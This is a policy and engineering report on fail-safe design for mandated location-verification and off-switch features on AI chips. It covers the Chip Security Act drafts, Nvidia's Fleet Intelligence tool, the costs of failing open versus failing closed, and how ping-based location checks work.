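# Fail-safe design for government-mandated chip features: what it would take and whether it can be proven

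## What could a government require a chip to do, and what do current bills ask for?

An AI accelerator ("chip" from here on) is a processor built to train and run AI models in a data centre. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China, citing their military uses. Those controls work mainly through paperwork at the point of sale. An exporter names the buyer and the destination, gets a licence if one is needed, and ships the chips. After that, the government has few ways to know where a chip is. One proposed solution is a mandated feature, meaning a function that law or regulation requires a chip, its firmware or its operator to have.

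Smuggling prompted legislators to try to close the gap. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the main US bill, cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, an Nvidia generation that US rules bar from sale to China. In March, the Justice Department opened a single prosecution against three defendants over AI chips worth $2.5 billion and allegedly bound for China, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. FDD Action also points to an investigation of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, some of whose chips turned up inside a Huawei processor. A location check built into Nvidia's products would not have helped in that case, because Huawei controls the processor's firmware.

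### The parts of a chip that a mandated feature would use

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a chip or its board. It starts the chip and controls things like clock speed, memory and power. Designers can replace it after sale by sending out an update, so the chip's behaviour can change.

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds the chip's secret key and checks firmware before it runs. The check relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can verify. When the chip powers on, the root of trust checks the firmware for the designer's signature and does not start firmware that lacks it. The chip's own secret key serves a separate purpose, proving that the chip is a particular genuine unit.

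Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the firmware it is running. Nvidia describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. An agent, a small program on the server, requests measurements of the GPU's current state. The GPU signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. The agent then sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia verification service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia produces these reference values alongside each build of the GPU's start-up firmware.

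A pass means that a genuine chip with the expected firmware answered, whether the chip was in Virginia or Shenzhen. A location check therefore needs something more, usually a server at a known place that times the chip's replies.

### Reporting, licensing and stopping

Mandated features differ most in what they can do to the chip, and this matters more than the technology behind them.

A report-only feature can send information but cannot slow or stop the chip. It might send a signed identity, a firmware measurement, or a timed reply that someone else uses to estimate the chip's location. If the feature breaks, the chip keeps computing, but missing or wrong information can still cause serious harm. For example, a false report of smuggling could cause a lawful customer to lose its supply of chips.

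Under a licence requirement, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid signed authorisation. In a simple design, an authority signs a short file that names the chip and gives an expiry date. The firmware checks the signature and the date, and the chip slows down or stops if no renewal arrives in time.

An off-switch is any feature that can stop the chip, either on command or when an authorisation runs out, so a licence requirement that halts the chip at expiry counts as one. A stop command must reach the chip, so a smuggler can defeat it by keeping the chip off the network. An expiring licence is much harder to evade because it needs no message to stop the chip, but a broken renewal server could stop lawful chips along with smuggled ones. Geofencing, which restricts a chip outside an approved area, combines a location check with an off-switch and has the faults of both.

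The boundaries depend partly on software. A chip with an identity key and signed firmware updates already has most of what a licence check needs. Whether a report-only feature stays report-only depends largely on who can sign the chip's firmware updates.

### Who might do what wrong

In the United States, the regulator would be the Commerce Department, acting through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau could mistake an outage for smuggling or demand far more data than it needs. If it had an off-switch, it could also stop chips to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, and foreign buyers have some reason to worry about that. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning about its verification functions, and that it was unclear whether Nvidia could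 disable hardware remotely.

The chip designer writes the firmware and normally holds the signing keys. One bad update could reach a large share of the world's accelerators. The designer also has a commercial reason to build a weak detector, because it earns revenue even from chips that are later diverted. Customers may also suspect the designer of keeping a backdoor.

Most operators, the companies that run the chips, are lawful customers who want their machines to keep working. A dishonest one might block the reporting software, rent computing time to a barred customer, or move chips out of the building after an inspection. Smugglers have one advantage over operators, which is physical possession of the chip for as long as they need. They can try to extract its secret key, replace its firmware, or have an accomplice's machine respond in its place.

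An outside attacker wants to turn the feature against the chips' owners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes this its main argument against the bill, saying that mandatory location verification would create vulnerabilities in the systems the chips power, both in the United States and in allied countries. The strength of this objection depends on the feature. Inspections carried out in person add no code to attack. Taking over a read-only reporting tool would mainly show an attacker who has which chips, and might also give them a foothold on the server, while taking over an off-switch would let them halt data centres.

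### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to 2026

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, sponsored the *Chip Security Act* in 2025. The original US House text, from May 2025, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to mandate location verification on every covered chip before export, within 180 days of enactment.

Later drafts loosened this. In July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed a choice of methods, and an August 2025 version from the US House of Representatives (2025) moved the deadline to one year. The fullest later text is the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June 2026.

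| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Enable reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Permitted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits or inventories; company attestations; ping-based location checks; other mechanisms that Commerce accepts |
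| Main deadlines | Requirement in force within 180 days | Report to Congress within 210 days, proposed rules within 270 days, final rule and requirement within one year |
| What triggers a report to Commerce | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | At Commerce's option, failure of the mechanism to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, including cases with evidence of tampering |
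| Time to verify or repair | No allowance | "Reasonable time", which the final rule would define |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year; Commerce must then require those it judges appropriate within two more years | Study within two years; Commerce may then require those it judges appropriate within two more years |
| Hardware changes | No limit | No direction to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware |

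The June text would let Commerce choose audits alone, which require nothing from the chip, so the bill might not mandate any chip feature. American Compass, a think tank campaigning for the bill, nevertheless describes it as requiring location verification technology. Commerce could use pings in one country and audits in another, since the mechanisms may vary by region and by party. Company attestations also require nothing from the chip. In the bill, an attestation is a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not a chip's signature on its firmware measurements. The company must be based in the United States or be one that Commerce considers reliable.

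This flexibility makes violations harder to detect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest operator could bring chips back, or hide the evidence, before the inspector arrives. Rehman disclaims any legal training and was reading the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, but the objection still holds because the June text keeps the same word. Commerce could fix this by rule, but the definition doesn't require it to.

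The March version required chips to carry a mechanism enabling reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires this only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress after the initial assessment. The Secretary must impose the requirement but also writes the recommendations that limit it, so a cautious Secretary could recommend very little.

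Both the May 2025 and June 2026 texts limit the initial requirement to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. Together with the one-year deadline, this nearly rules out a new secure circuit, which would take longer to design and manufacture. The first mandated feature, if it involves the chip at all, would have to run on the firmware and keys that chips already have. The timetable also leaves little time for testing. If Commerce used every day available, it would issue proposed rules 60 days after its report to Congress and the final rule 95 days after the proposed rules, with public comment in between.

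The part of the June text most relevant to fail-safe design is how it treats a failed check. The 2025 bill required an exporter to report when it obtained credible information that something was wrong. Under the June text, the final rule may require a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted. A missing response could therefore trigger a report, whether the cause is smuggling, a cut cable or a crashed server. The text allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, which keeps false alarms from flooding the Bureau. It does not say how long that is, and a limit of an hour would create a very different system from a limit of a week or three months. A failed check also has no technical consequence under the text, so the chip keeps working while people investigate.

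The June text has a waiver, but a technical fault would probably not qualify for it. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers had failed to deal with problems arising from foreign chips outside the law's reach. The Secretary must also give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A serious security hole in a required mechanism would call for a faster route, most likely an emergency change to the rule itself.

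The June text covers only chips that are designed or marketed for data centres and fall under listed export-control categories. It leaves out ordinary central processors and most network switches. A "destination of concern" is any country under a US arms embargo, including China, or any other country that the Secretary adds. The bill would also allow Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

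### Is a kill switch forbidden?

The operative part of the June text ends with "rules of construction", which are instructions for interpreting the rest. The most important is that nothing in the section may be construed to "direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity. The May 2025 bill had no such clause and instead required the Secretary to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

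Because the operative verb is "direct", the clause means that the Act does not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, and nobody could use this law to force one into the rules through the courts. The clause does not establish that Commerce lacks the power to require one. A prohibition would say "the Secretary may not require", so supporters overstate the clause when they call it a ban on kill switches. It also leaves chip designers free to build in an off-switch voluntarily.

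An off-switch would be hard to justify under the Act's primary requirement, which concerns verifying whether a chip has gone astray, because stopping a chip doesn't verify that. The provision for later enhancements is the likelier path. It requires the Secretary to examine methods that prevent tampering, along with any other method considered appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", and allows the Secretary to then require the enhancements judged appropriate. A licence requirement arguably counts as a method of preventing unauthorized use. Another rule of construction preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export licences, so an official who wanted an off-switch might look to those powers instead.

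One could reasonably argue that the kill-switch line is a real limit. The same list includes a line about not applying the requirements to chips inside the United States, and the drafters surely meant that as a real limit, even though it uses the same verb. A court might conclude that they meant every line on the list as a limit, including the one on kill switches. Defying that line would also be politically awkward. But changing one word would have settled the question, and without that change, a foreign customer deciding whether to depend on American chips for ten years would be relying on an inference about the drafters' intent.

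Two smaller gaps matter to engineers. The clause on physical changes to hardware covers only location verification, so it doesn't apply to a tamper sensor or a new secure element added for another purpose. There is also no test for "meaningfully undermine." Almost any remote reporting function adds some attack surface, so someone will have to decide how much is meaningful, and on what evidence.

### Where the bill stands

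The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass. By July, the Senate's annual defence bill was due to include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which covers chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released a negotiated defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that it includes language from all three acts.

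The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the late push to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive from both parties and to doubts about whether the company's leadership had complied with export law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within the week, but on 9 December the bill was not yet law. "Language from" an earlier bill may have been heavily rewritten, so the June provisions are only a guide to the negotiated text. It remains to be checked whether the kill-switch clause still depends on the word "direct" and whether the text still allows time to repair a failed mechanism.

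Another 2026 proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would be a chip mandate only if its definitions or technical requirements covered hardware. A law can require a company to be able to shut down an AI system without requiring anything of the processor, since the company could stop a program or cut power to a building.

### Nvidia's own requirement

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is a supplier's condition, not a legal mandate, but it is the closest thing to a working example of a report-only feature at scale. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the company's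 wider compliance push to matter most to partners with business in places like Malaysia and Singapore, which Commerce's new rules on remote access to GPU servers also cover.

The requirement reverses Nvidia's earlier position that location verification was opt-in. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that position when Nvidia was first testing the software, along with the company's statement that the tool was not a kill switch. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported that the software estimated location from GPU telemetry and the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The tool's use has changed more than its design. Nvidia says the agent is read-only and cannot modify the server's configuration, and it has published the source code so customers can check what the agent collects. Integrity checks run daily or on demand,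 and the results go to a dashboard.

Nvidia says the service so far covers over 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the millions in use. It monitors Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper hardware seems able to support attestation, because Intel's documentation for its own verification service lists attestation for the H100, a Hopper chip. Until Nvidia extends attestation to Hopper, the service's reports about a large stock of older but still valuable chips will lack cryptographic backing.

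The more basic limit is that the customer installs the agent. A smuggler will not install it, and a dishonest operator can remove it before moving the chips. At most, Nvidia would see that a chip had stopped reporting, which could also happen because of a firewall change or a failed power supply.

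## What does "fail-safe" mean when the regulator and the chip's owner fear different failures?

When a chip stops responding, the regulator fears that smugglers have it, and the owner fears being accused when the cause is a broken cable. Engineers have to decide in advance what the chip does next. A chip fails open if it keeps working when it cannot complete a check, and fails closed if it stops or runs under restrictions. A fail-safe chip goes to whichever state its designers chose as the least harmful, which could be running or stopped, depending on whose losses they counted.

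### Safe for whom

The standard answer in computer security is to refuse access to anyone who has not been explicitly permitted, a principle the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 under the name "fail-safe defaults". They reasoned that an error in a list of permitted people usually locks out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a list of banned people lets someone in, and nobody may ever notice. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people inside get out in an emergency but does not let outsiders in.

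Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that refusing access was safe in 1975 because of an unstated assumption that people use computers to get information. Someone who is refused a file still has everything they had before. This stops being true once the computer controls something physical. Massacci's example is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. Attackers flooded its internet connection, and the heaters responded to the lost connection by rebooting. Rebooting did not restore the connection, so they kept rebooting, which eventually shut the heating down. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall. The attack turned off the heat only because the designers had chosen to make the heaters reboot when they lost their connection.

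An AI chip is more like the heater than the file, because a lawful owner who loses permission mid-job loses work in progress. The effect of refusing by default also depends on what needs permission. Missing permission stops the chip if it needs permission to run, but keeps it running if the regulator needs permission to stop it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, defines *fail safe* and *fail secure* separately. A system that fails safe prevents damage to specified data, property or lives, although the failure might compromise security. A system that fails secure stays secure, although the failure might still damage something. A lawful owner wants a mandated feature to fail safe, while a regulator wants it to fail secure. NIST also defines *fail soft*, a mode close to what engineers call graceful degradation,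 in which the system ends only the affected, non-essential functions. For example, a chip might finish its current job and refuse to start another, or run at reduced speed.

In its catalogue of security controls, NIST asks each organisation to name the state a system should fail into and the information the system should preserve to restart with less disruption. The failures covered include loss of communications, and the possible responses include shutting down, contacting staff and doing nothing. Doing nothing can therefore be a proper fail-safe procedure if someone chose it deliberately. Massacci complains that such standards call for a choice between failing open and failing closed but give no method for making it. That is tolerable for a company that bears the results of its own choice, but a mandated feature has at least two parties who would choose differently.

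### Nuclear weapons have the same conflict

A US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines "never" by limiting the probability of a premature detonation before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals. The limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. According to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), US Strategic Command treats "always" as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to carry it out.

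The hardware that prevents accidental detonation works in layers. Designers put the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that blocks stray electricity, and the only way through it is via switches called stronglinks. Each stronglink responds to a single complex pattern of pulses, and a wrong pattern locks it in the safe position. A person has to enter one of the patterns, which the weapon does not store, and the other comes from sensors that recognise the expected flight path. A fierce enough fire could still destroy a stronglink, so designers add a weaklink, which the weapon needs to detonate and which breaks under less stress than the stronglink. By the time the barrier gives way, the weapon can no longer detonate. None of this needs power, a message or a human decision at the moment of the accident. The nearest equivalent on a chip is an expiring licence.

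Permissive action links guard against people misusing nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks describes them as codes that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed to buying them for all weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether US or allied forces held them. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and it must then go back to the factory.

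These locks did not remove the conflict between safety and readiness, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could improve both. For a long time, the Navy left the locks off its submarines' weapons, partly because a submerged submarine is hard to communicate with, and relied instead on procedures that involve most of the crew. A submarine that lost contact with shore would therefore not have been locked out of its weapons for lack of a code.

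Nuclear weapon locks differ from chip off-switches in who owns the locked device. The United States owned the weapons it locked, even those at allied bases, so in accepting that a lock might block a legitimate launch, it risked its own defence. When a government puts an off-switch on an exported chip, most of the harm from a false trip falls on someone else. The foreign chip buyer is more like Italy, whose government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive.

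The losses differ too. A nuclear weapon sits unused for nearly all its life, so keeping it locked usually does little harm, whereas a stopped chip loses its owner money from the first minute. One unauthorised detonation could destroy a city, while one more diverted chip adds slightly to a large illicit stock. A limit of one in a billion makes sense for the weapon, but for the chip somebody has to weigh stoppages against diversions, which are both bearable and fairly common.

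### Seven failures and what they cost

The table assumes that the feature can stop the chip and that the chip has a lawful owner. If the feature can only report, the closest equivalent to failing closed is for the regulator to cut off the owner's supply of new chips.

| Failure | If the chip keeps working | If the chip stops |
|---|---|---|
| Lost network | The regulator cannot tell a cut cable from a smuggled chip. The owner loses nothing. | The owner loses work, and anyone able to block the connection can cause it. The regulator gets the blame. |
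| Dead server | The regulator loses sight of every chip that relies on the server. Owners lose nothing. | Many owners lose work at once through someone else's fault. The regulator may face claims for damages. |
| Expired authorisation | The regulator's deadline has no force against a smuggler. The owner has time to fix a late renewal. | A clerical error or a wrong clock halts the owner's machines. The regulator keeps a deadline that works offline. |
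| Corrupted firmware | The regulator cannot trust the chip's reports. The owner may be running hostile code on private data. | The owner has a dead chip until someone repairs it. The designer has to supply the repair. |
| Suspected tampering | A real attacker gets more time with the chip, at the regulator's expense. | An oversensitive sensor or routine maintenance costs the owner a working chip. |
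| Stolen key | The regulator accepts forged reports or licences. With some keys, the thief can also stop the owner's chips. | Owners of every chip that relies on the key wait for a new one. The designer may have to replace hardware. |
| Unlawful order | The owner is protected, but the regulator's lawful orders may meet the same resistance. | The owner loses the chip to an abuse of power, and the designer loses foreign customers. |

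A chip can't distinguish a lost network connection from a dead server. The regulator usually can, because one building losing contact suggests a local fault, while ten thousand chips losing contact in the same minute suggests a central one. This is a reason not to let the chip's firmware alone decide how to respond. The risk of a central fault is also a reason to have more than one server, built differently, so that a single bug doesn't disable them all. NIST recommends diversity to guard against such common failures, but warns that the added complexity creates new opportunities for mistakes.

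An authorisation can expire because the regulator refused to renew it or because the renewal got lost. If the regulator signs its refusals, a chip could stop as soon as it receives one and allow more time when nothing arrives. But a smuggler will block the refusal. To stop a disconnected chip, the feature must therefore eventually shut it down when no message arrives, and a lawful owner with a broken connection has only until then to fix it.

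Corrupted firmware is the easiest case, because neither party wants unknown code in control of the chip. The root of trust should block the corrupted firmware from starting, and a stored copy of the last good version would spare the owner most of the loss. Suspected tampering is harder because, although the owner may want to know about an intruder as much as the regulator does, the right response depends on how often the tamper sensor is wrong.

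Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a thief with physical access might extract a chip's identity key. An impostor could then answer in the chip's place. Cancelling the stolen key is the fail-closed response, but it is cheap only if chips can accept a new key. If the flaw is in the hardware, fixing it could mean replacing millions of expensive chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

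Failing open and failing closed describe what happens when a check cannot finish. Neither term really fits an unlawful order with a valid signature, because the check finishes normally. Firmware cannot determine whether an official had legal grounds to sign, so protection has to come earlier, either from the people whose consent the signature requires or from a delay long enough for a court to act.

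### When stopping a silent chip is worth it

Suppose that a chip has gone silent. Let *p* be the chance that someone has diverted it, *D* the loss from leaving a diverted chip running, and *F* the loss from stopping a lawful one. Leaving the chip alone costs *p* × *D* on average, and stopping it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Stopping is therefore the better choice only if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

This assumes that the stop actually works and that correct decisions cost nothing. Both assumptions favour stopping.

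The chance *p* depends on how many silent chips are lawful, and people tend to underestimate that number. In an illustrative case with 100,000 chips, every diverted chip is silent, and 1% of lawful chips miss any given check because of ordinary faults.

| Share of chips diverted | Diverted and silent | Lawful and silent | *p* | Stop only if a false trip costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 980 | 67% | 2 times a missed diversion |
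| 0.4% | 400 | 996 | 29% | 0.4 times a missed diversion |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% | 0.1 times a missed diversion |

The check is equally good in all three rows, so the change in the amount of smuggling alone turns silence from fairly strong evidence into weak evidence.

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, stresses how uncertain such estimates are, since they build on the smuggling that investigators have caught. Feldgoise thinks it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. The true total would be twice the visible part in the first case and ten times in the second, a factor of five,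 which is also the gap between the first two rows of the table. The share would also vary by buyer, so a regulator could reasonably use a higher figure for a new trading company than for a large cloud provider with a long record.

Competent smugglers make silence less informative. If accomplices' machines answered for half of the diverted chips in the top row, *p* among the silent chips would fall from 67% to about 51%. A stop rule would then mainly affect lawful owners and careless smugglers.

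Repeating the check helps much more if each miss is independent of the last. In the bottom row, a lawful chip would then miss two checks in a row only once in 10,000 times, and a second miss would raise *p* from 9% to 91%. But a firewall rule that blocks today's check will block tomorrow's as well. If half of the lawful misses come from faults that last until someone repairs them, the second miss raises *p* only to about 17%, and further misses leave it there until the repairs happen. Waiting longer than most repairs take therefore does far more good than checking more often. Weapons designers relied on the same arithmetic. They trusted a single stronglink to fail only about once in a thousand times, so they needed two independent ones to reach one in a million.

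A dead server is the extreme case of dependence because it silences every chip at once. Silence then does not help distinguish diverted chips from the rest, so *p* falls to the share of chips that smugglers had already diverted, 2% or 0.1%. A feature that stops chips automatically should therefore suspend itself when too many go silent together.

The harder problem is agreeing on *D* and *F*. If each side counts only its own losses, the regulator will put *F* near zero and stop every silent chip, while the owner will put *D* near zero and stop none. Making the regulator compensate owners for false trips could narrow the gap, because the regulator would then bear part of *F*. Stopping one chip can halt a job that runs on thousands, so *F* may be much larger than the value of that chip's time. *D* is smaller than it first appears if the regulator will learn the truth soon, because it then covers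 only the computing the smuggler does in the meantime.

### Does failing open invite people to cause the failure?

The main objection to failing open is that a dishonest operator who knows a disconnected chip keeps working will disconnect it. That premise is correct. If nothing happens when a chip stops reporting, the feature catches only people who didn't try to evade it.

Failing closed has the same weakness, but to a different attacker. If a chip stops when it loses its connection, a rival company or hostile government can halt a data centre by blocking that connection, without breaking into anything, much as the attackers in Lappeenranta halted the heaters. A long grace period makes this harder but gives the smuggler just as much extra time.

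The usual answer is that when a chip doesn't respond, the regulator can send an inspector instead of shutting the chip down. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends using timed replies from chips to generate leads and physical inspections to follow them up. Even CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill of the same name, rejects kill switches, so the bill's supporters are relying on people to act on the reports.

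Inspection does well on paper. In the top row of the table, where *D* and *F* are both 100, the expected loss is 67 if a silent chip is left alone and 33 if it is stopped. If an inspection costs 5 and happens quickly enough to prevent nine-tenths of the loss from a diverted chip, the expected loss, including the inspection, falls to about 12, because inspection avoids most of the harm from both false trips and diversion.

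That result holds only if the inspector can recover the chip. If the chip is already in Shenzhen, the inspector finds an empty rack, the smuggler keeps using the chip, and the average cost rises to 72, slightly worse than doing nothing. The visit then helps only by punishing the buyer and deterring the next one. If inspectors visit one silent site in five, the penalty has to exceed five times the profit to make cheating unprofitable. A cloud provider that needs new chips every year has that much to lose, but a shell company set up for a single shipment does not, and it may have dissolved before the inspector arrives.

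Staffing is the other weak point. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as extremely constrained. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location checks would help by telling inspectors where to go. According to Tavenner, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections alone never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. Because chips are kept together in large numbers, checking a thousand silent chips might take only a few dozen visits. But dishonest operators could arrange harmless outages to keep inspectors busy. Rehman's complaint about predictable audits also applies, since an operator who chooses when to go silent can guess when inspectors will visit.

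Failing open and sending an inspector seems to me good enough for large, established operators, because it costs less than stopping chips and the operator has a business to protect. It is not enough for buyers with nothing to lose. An expiring licence would stop their chips even when an inspector could not reach them, but it would also expose every lawful owner to false shutdowns. A cheaper remedy might be to require a large deposit before the chips ship, and to keep it if the chips stop reporting and the buyer cannot produce them.

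## Can a location check fail without stopping or exposing the chip?

Most proposals for checking where a chip is use ping-based location verification, which times how long the chip takes to answer a message. AI Frontiers points out that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and that an attacker can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made an early case for timing. Timing is much less precise than GPS, but it is harder to fake and still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

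### How timing a reply limits a chip's distance

Engineers call the server that times the replies a landmark. A landmark in Singapore might check a chip in Malaysia like this:

1. The landmark and the chip open a connection and verify each other's identity.
2. The landmark generates a random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and returns the signature.
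4. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against the chip's public key.
5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The challenge has to be random because an operator who could predict it could prepare the answer and send it early, making the chip look closer than it is. Without the signature, any computer in Singapore could answer for the chip.

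No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. The maximum distance is

*d* = *v* × *RTT* / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *RTT* is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the message travels out and back. Light covers about 200,000 km per second in glass fibre and 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km at fibre speed, or 1,500 km at the full speed of light. The true distance is usually much shorter, since cables rarely run straight and every piece of equipment on the route adds delay.

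Whether the check assumes fibre speed or the speed of light can change its result. The southern coast of Hainan, a Chinese island province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply to the Singapore landmark rules out Hainan at either speed. A 15-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km at fibre speed but 2,250 km at the speed of light, so it rules out Hainan only if the message went through ordinary fibre. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light and put landmarks closer to the chips.

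Each landmark's distance limit defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. According to AI Frontiers, earlier research suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and a network around the main smuggling routes could be smaller. Showing only that a chip is outside China may take just one fast reply to a nearby landmark.

Small delays matter more when the regulator wants a precise location. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. Signing a message on a small security processor can take longer than that. Engineers can move the signature out of the timed step by having the chip and landmark agree on a temporary secret beforehand. The chip then answers with a short code computed from that secret and the challenge, which is much faster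 to produce than a signature. The secret must never leave the root of trust, or the operator could copy it to a machine in Singapore.

### Which way the errors run

A congested network, a detour around a broken cable or an overloaded processor can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so ordinary faults can only make the chip seem farther away. At worst, the circle of possible locations grows until it includes China, and the check should then return "cannot confirm". A smuggler gains nothing by relaying the challenge through a machine in Singapore, because the message still has to reach the real chip and come back.

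This also makes retries effective, because the landmark can keep only the fastest of many replies. If congestion delays 99 replies out of 100, the remaining one still proves that the chip was nearby when it answered.

The protection disappears if the software reports a best guess instead of a limit. Many internet location tools assume typical network delays and pick the position that best fits them. An operator who delays replies to some landmarks but not others can shift that guess in a chosen direction. Nvidia's tool gives an approximation, according to a company official cited in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). An approximation is fine for a customer's dashboard, but a regulator should also ask for the limit.

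A fault in the landmark, the server that times the chip's replies, can make the check give the wrong location. Someone might move the server without updating its recorded position, or its software might match a reply to the wrong challenge and calculate too short a time. An attacker who controls the landmark can make it report anything. As a result, the check could clear a smuggled chip or place a lawful chip near Hong Kong.

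The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security issue. With a stolen key, an accomplice in Singapore could answer every challenge promptly while the real chip worked in Shenzhen, and the records would show compliance. A thief could also frame the owner by answering from Hong Kong. If the same identity answered from two cities within a few milliseconds, that would reveal that someone had copied the key, but a competent smuggler would keep the real chip from answering.

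Scher and Thiergart also consider putting the check in a second processor alongside an existing chip. The two would have to be very hard to separate, or the operator could leave the second processor in Malaysia and ship the chip elsewhere.

### What a report-only design needs

For the chip to keep running when the location check fails, the code that answers challenges must have no way to change the chip's clock speed, power, memory or queue of jobs. Engineers could also create an off-switch by accident if they make the chip's driver wait for a location check to finish before starting a job, because a frozen check would then stop the chip. The chip should therefore start and run normally when the reporting software is missing, frozen or out of date. Limiting how many challenges the chip answers per minute would prevent an attacker from tying up the security processor, which other functions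 may need.

The chip should accept only the challenge, in a fixed format and length, and discard anything else. The operator's side should open the connection, so that the data centre doesn't have to let in unsolicited traffic. Chips should answer only landmarks with a valid certificate, since otherwise a stranger could use the same timing method to find them. Because outsiders choose what the chip signs, an attacker could also submit a "challenge" that is really part of a false firmware report and get the chip to sign it. To prevent this, the chip should add a fixed label to every location reply before signing, so that no other system would accept the signature.

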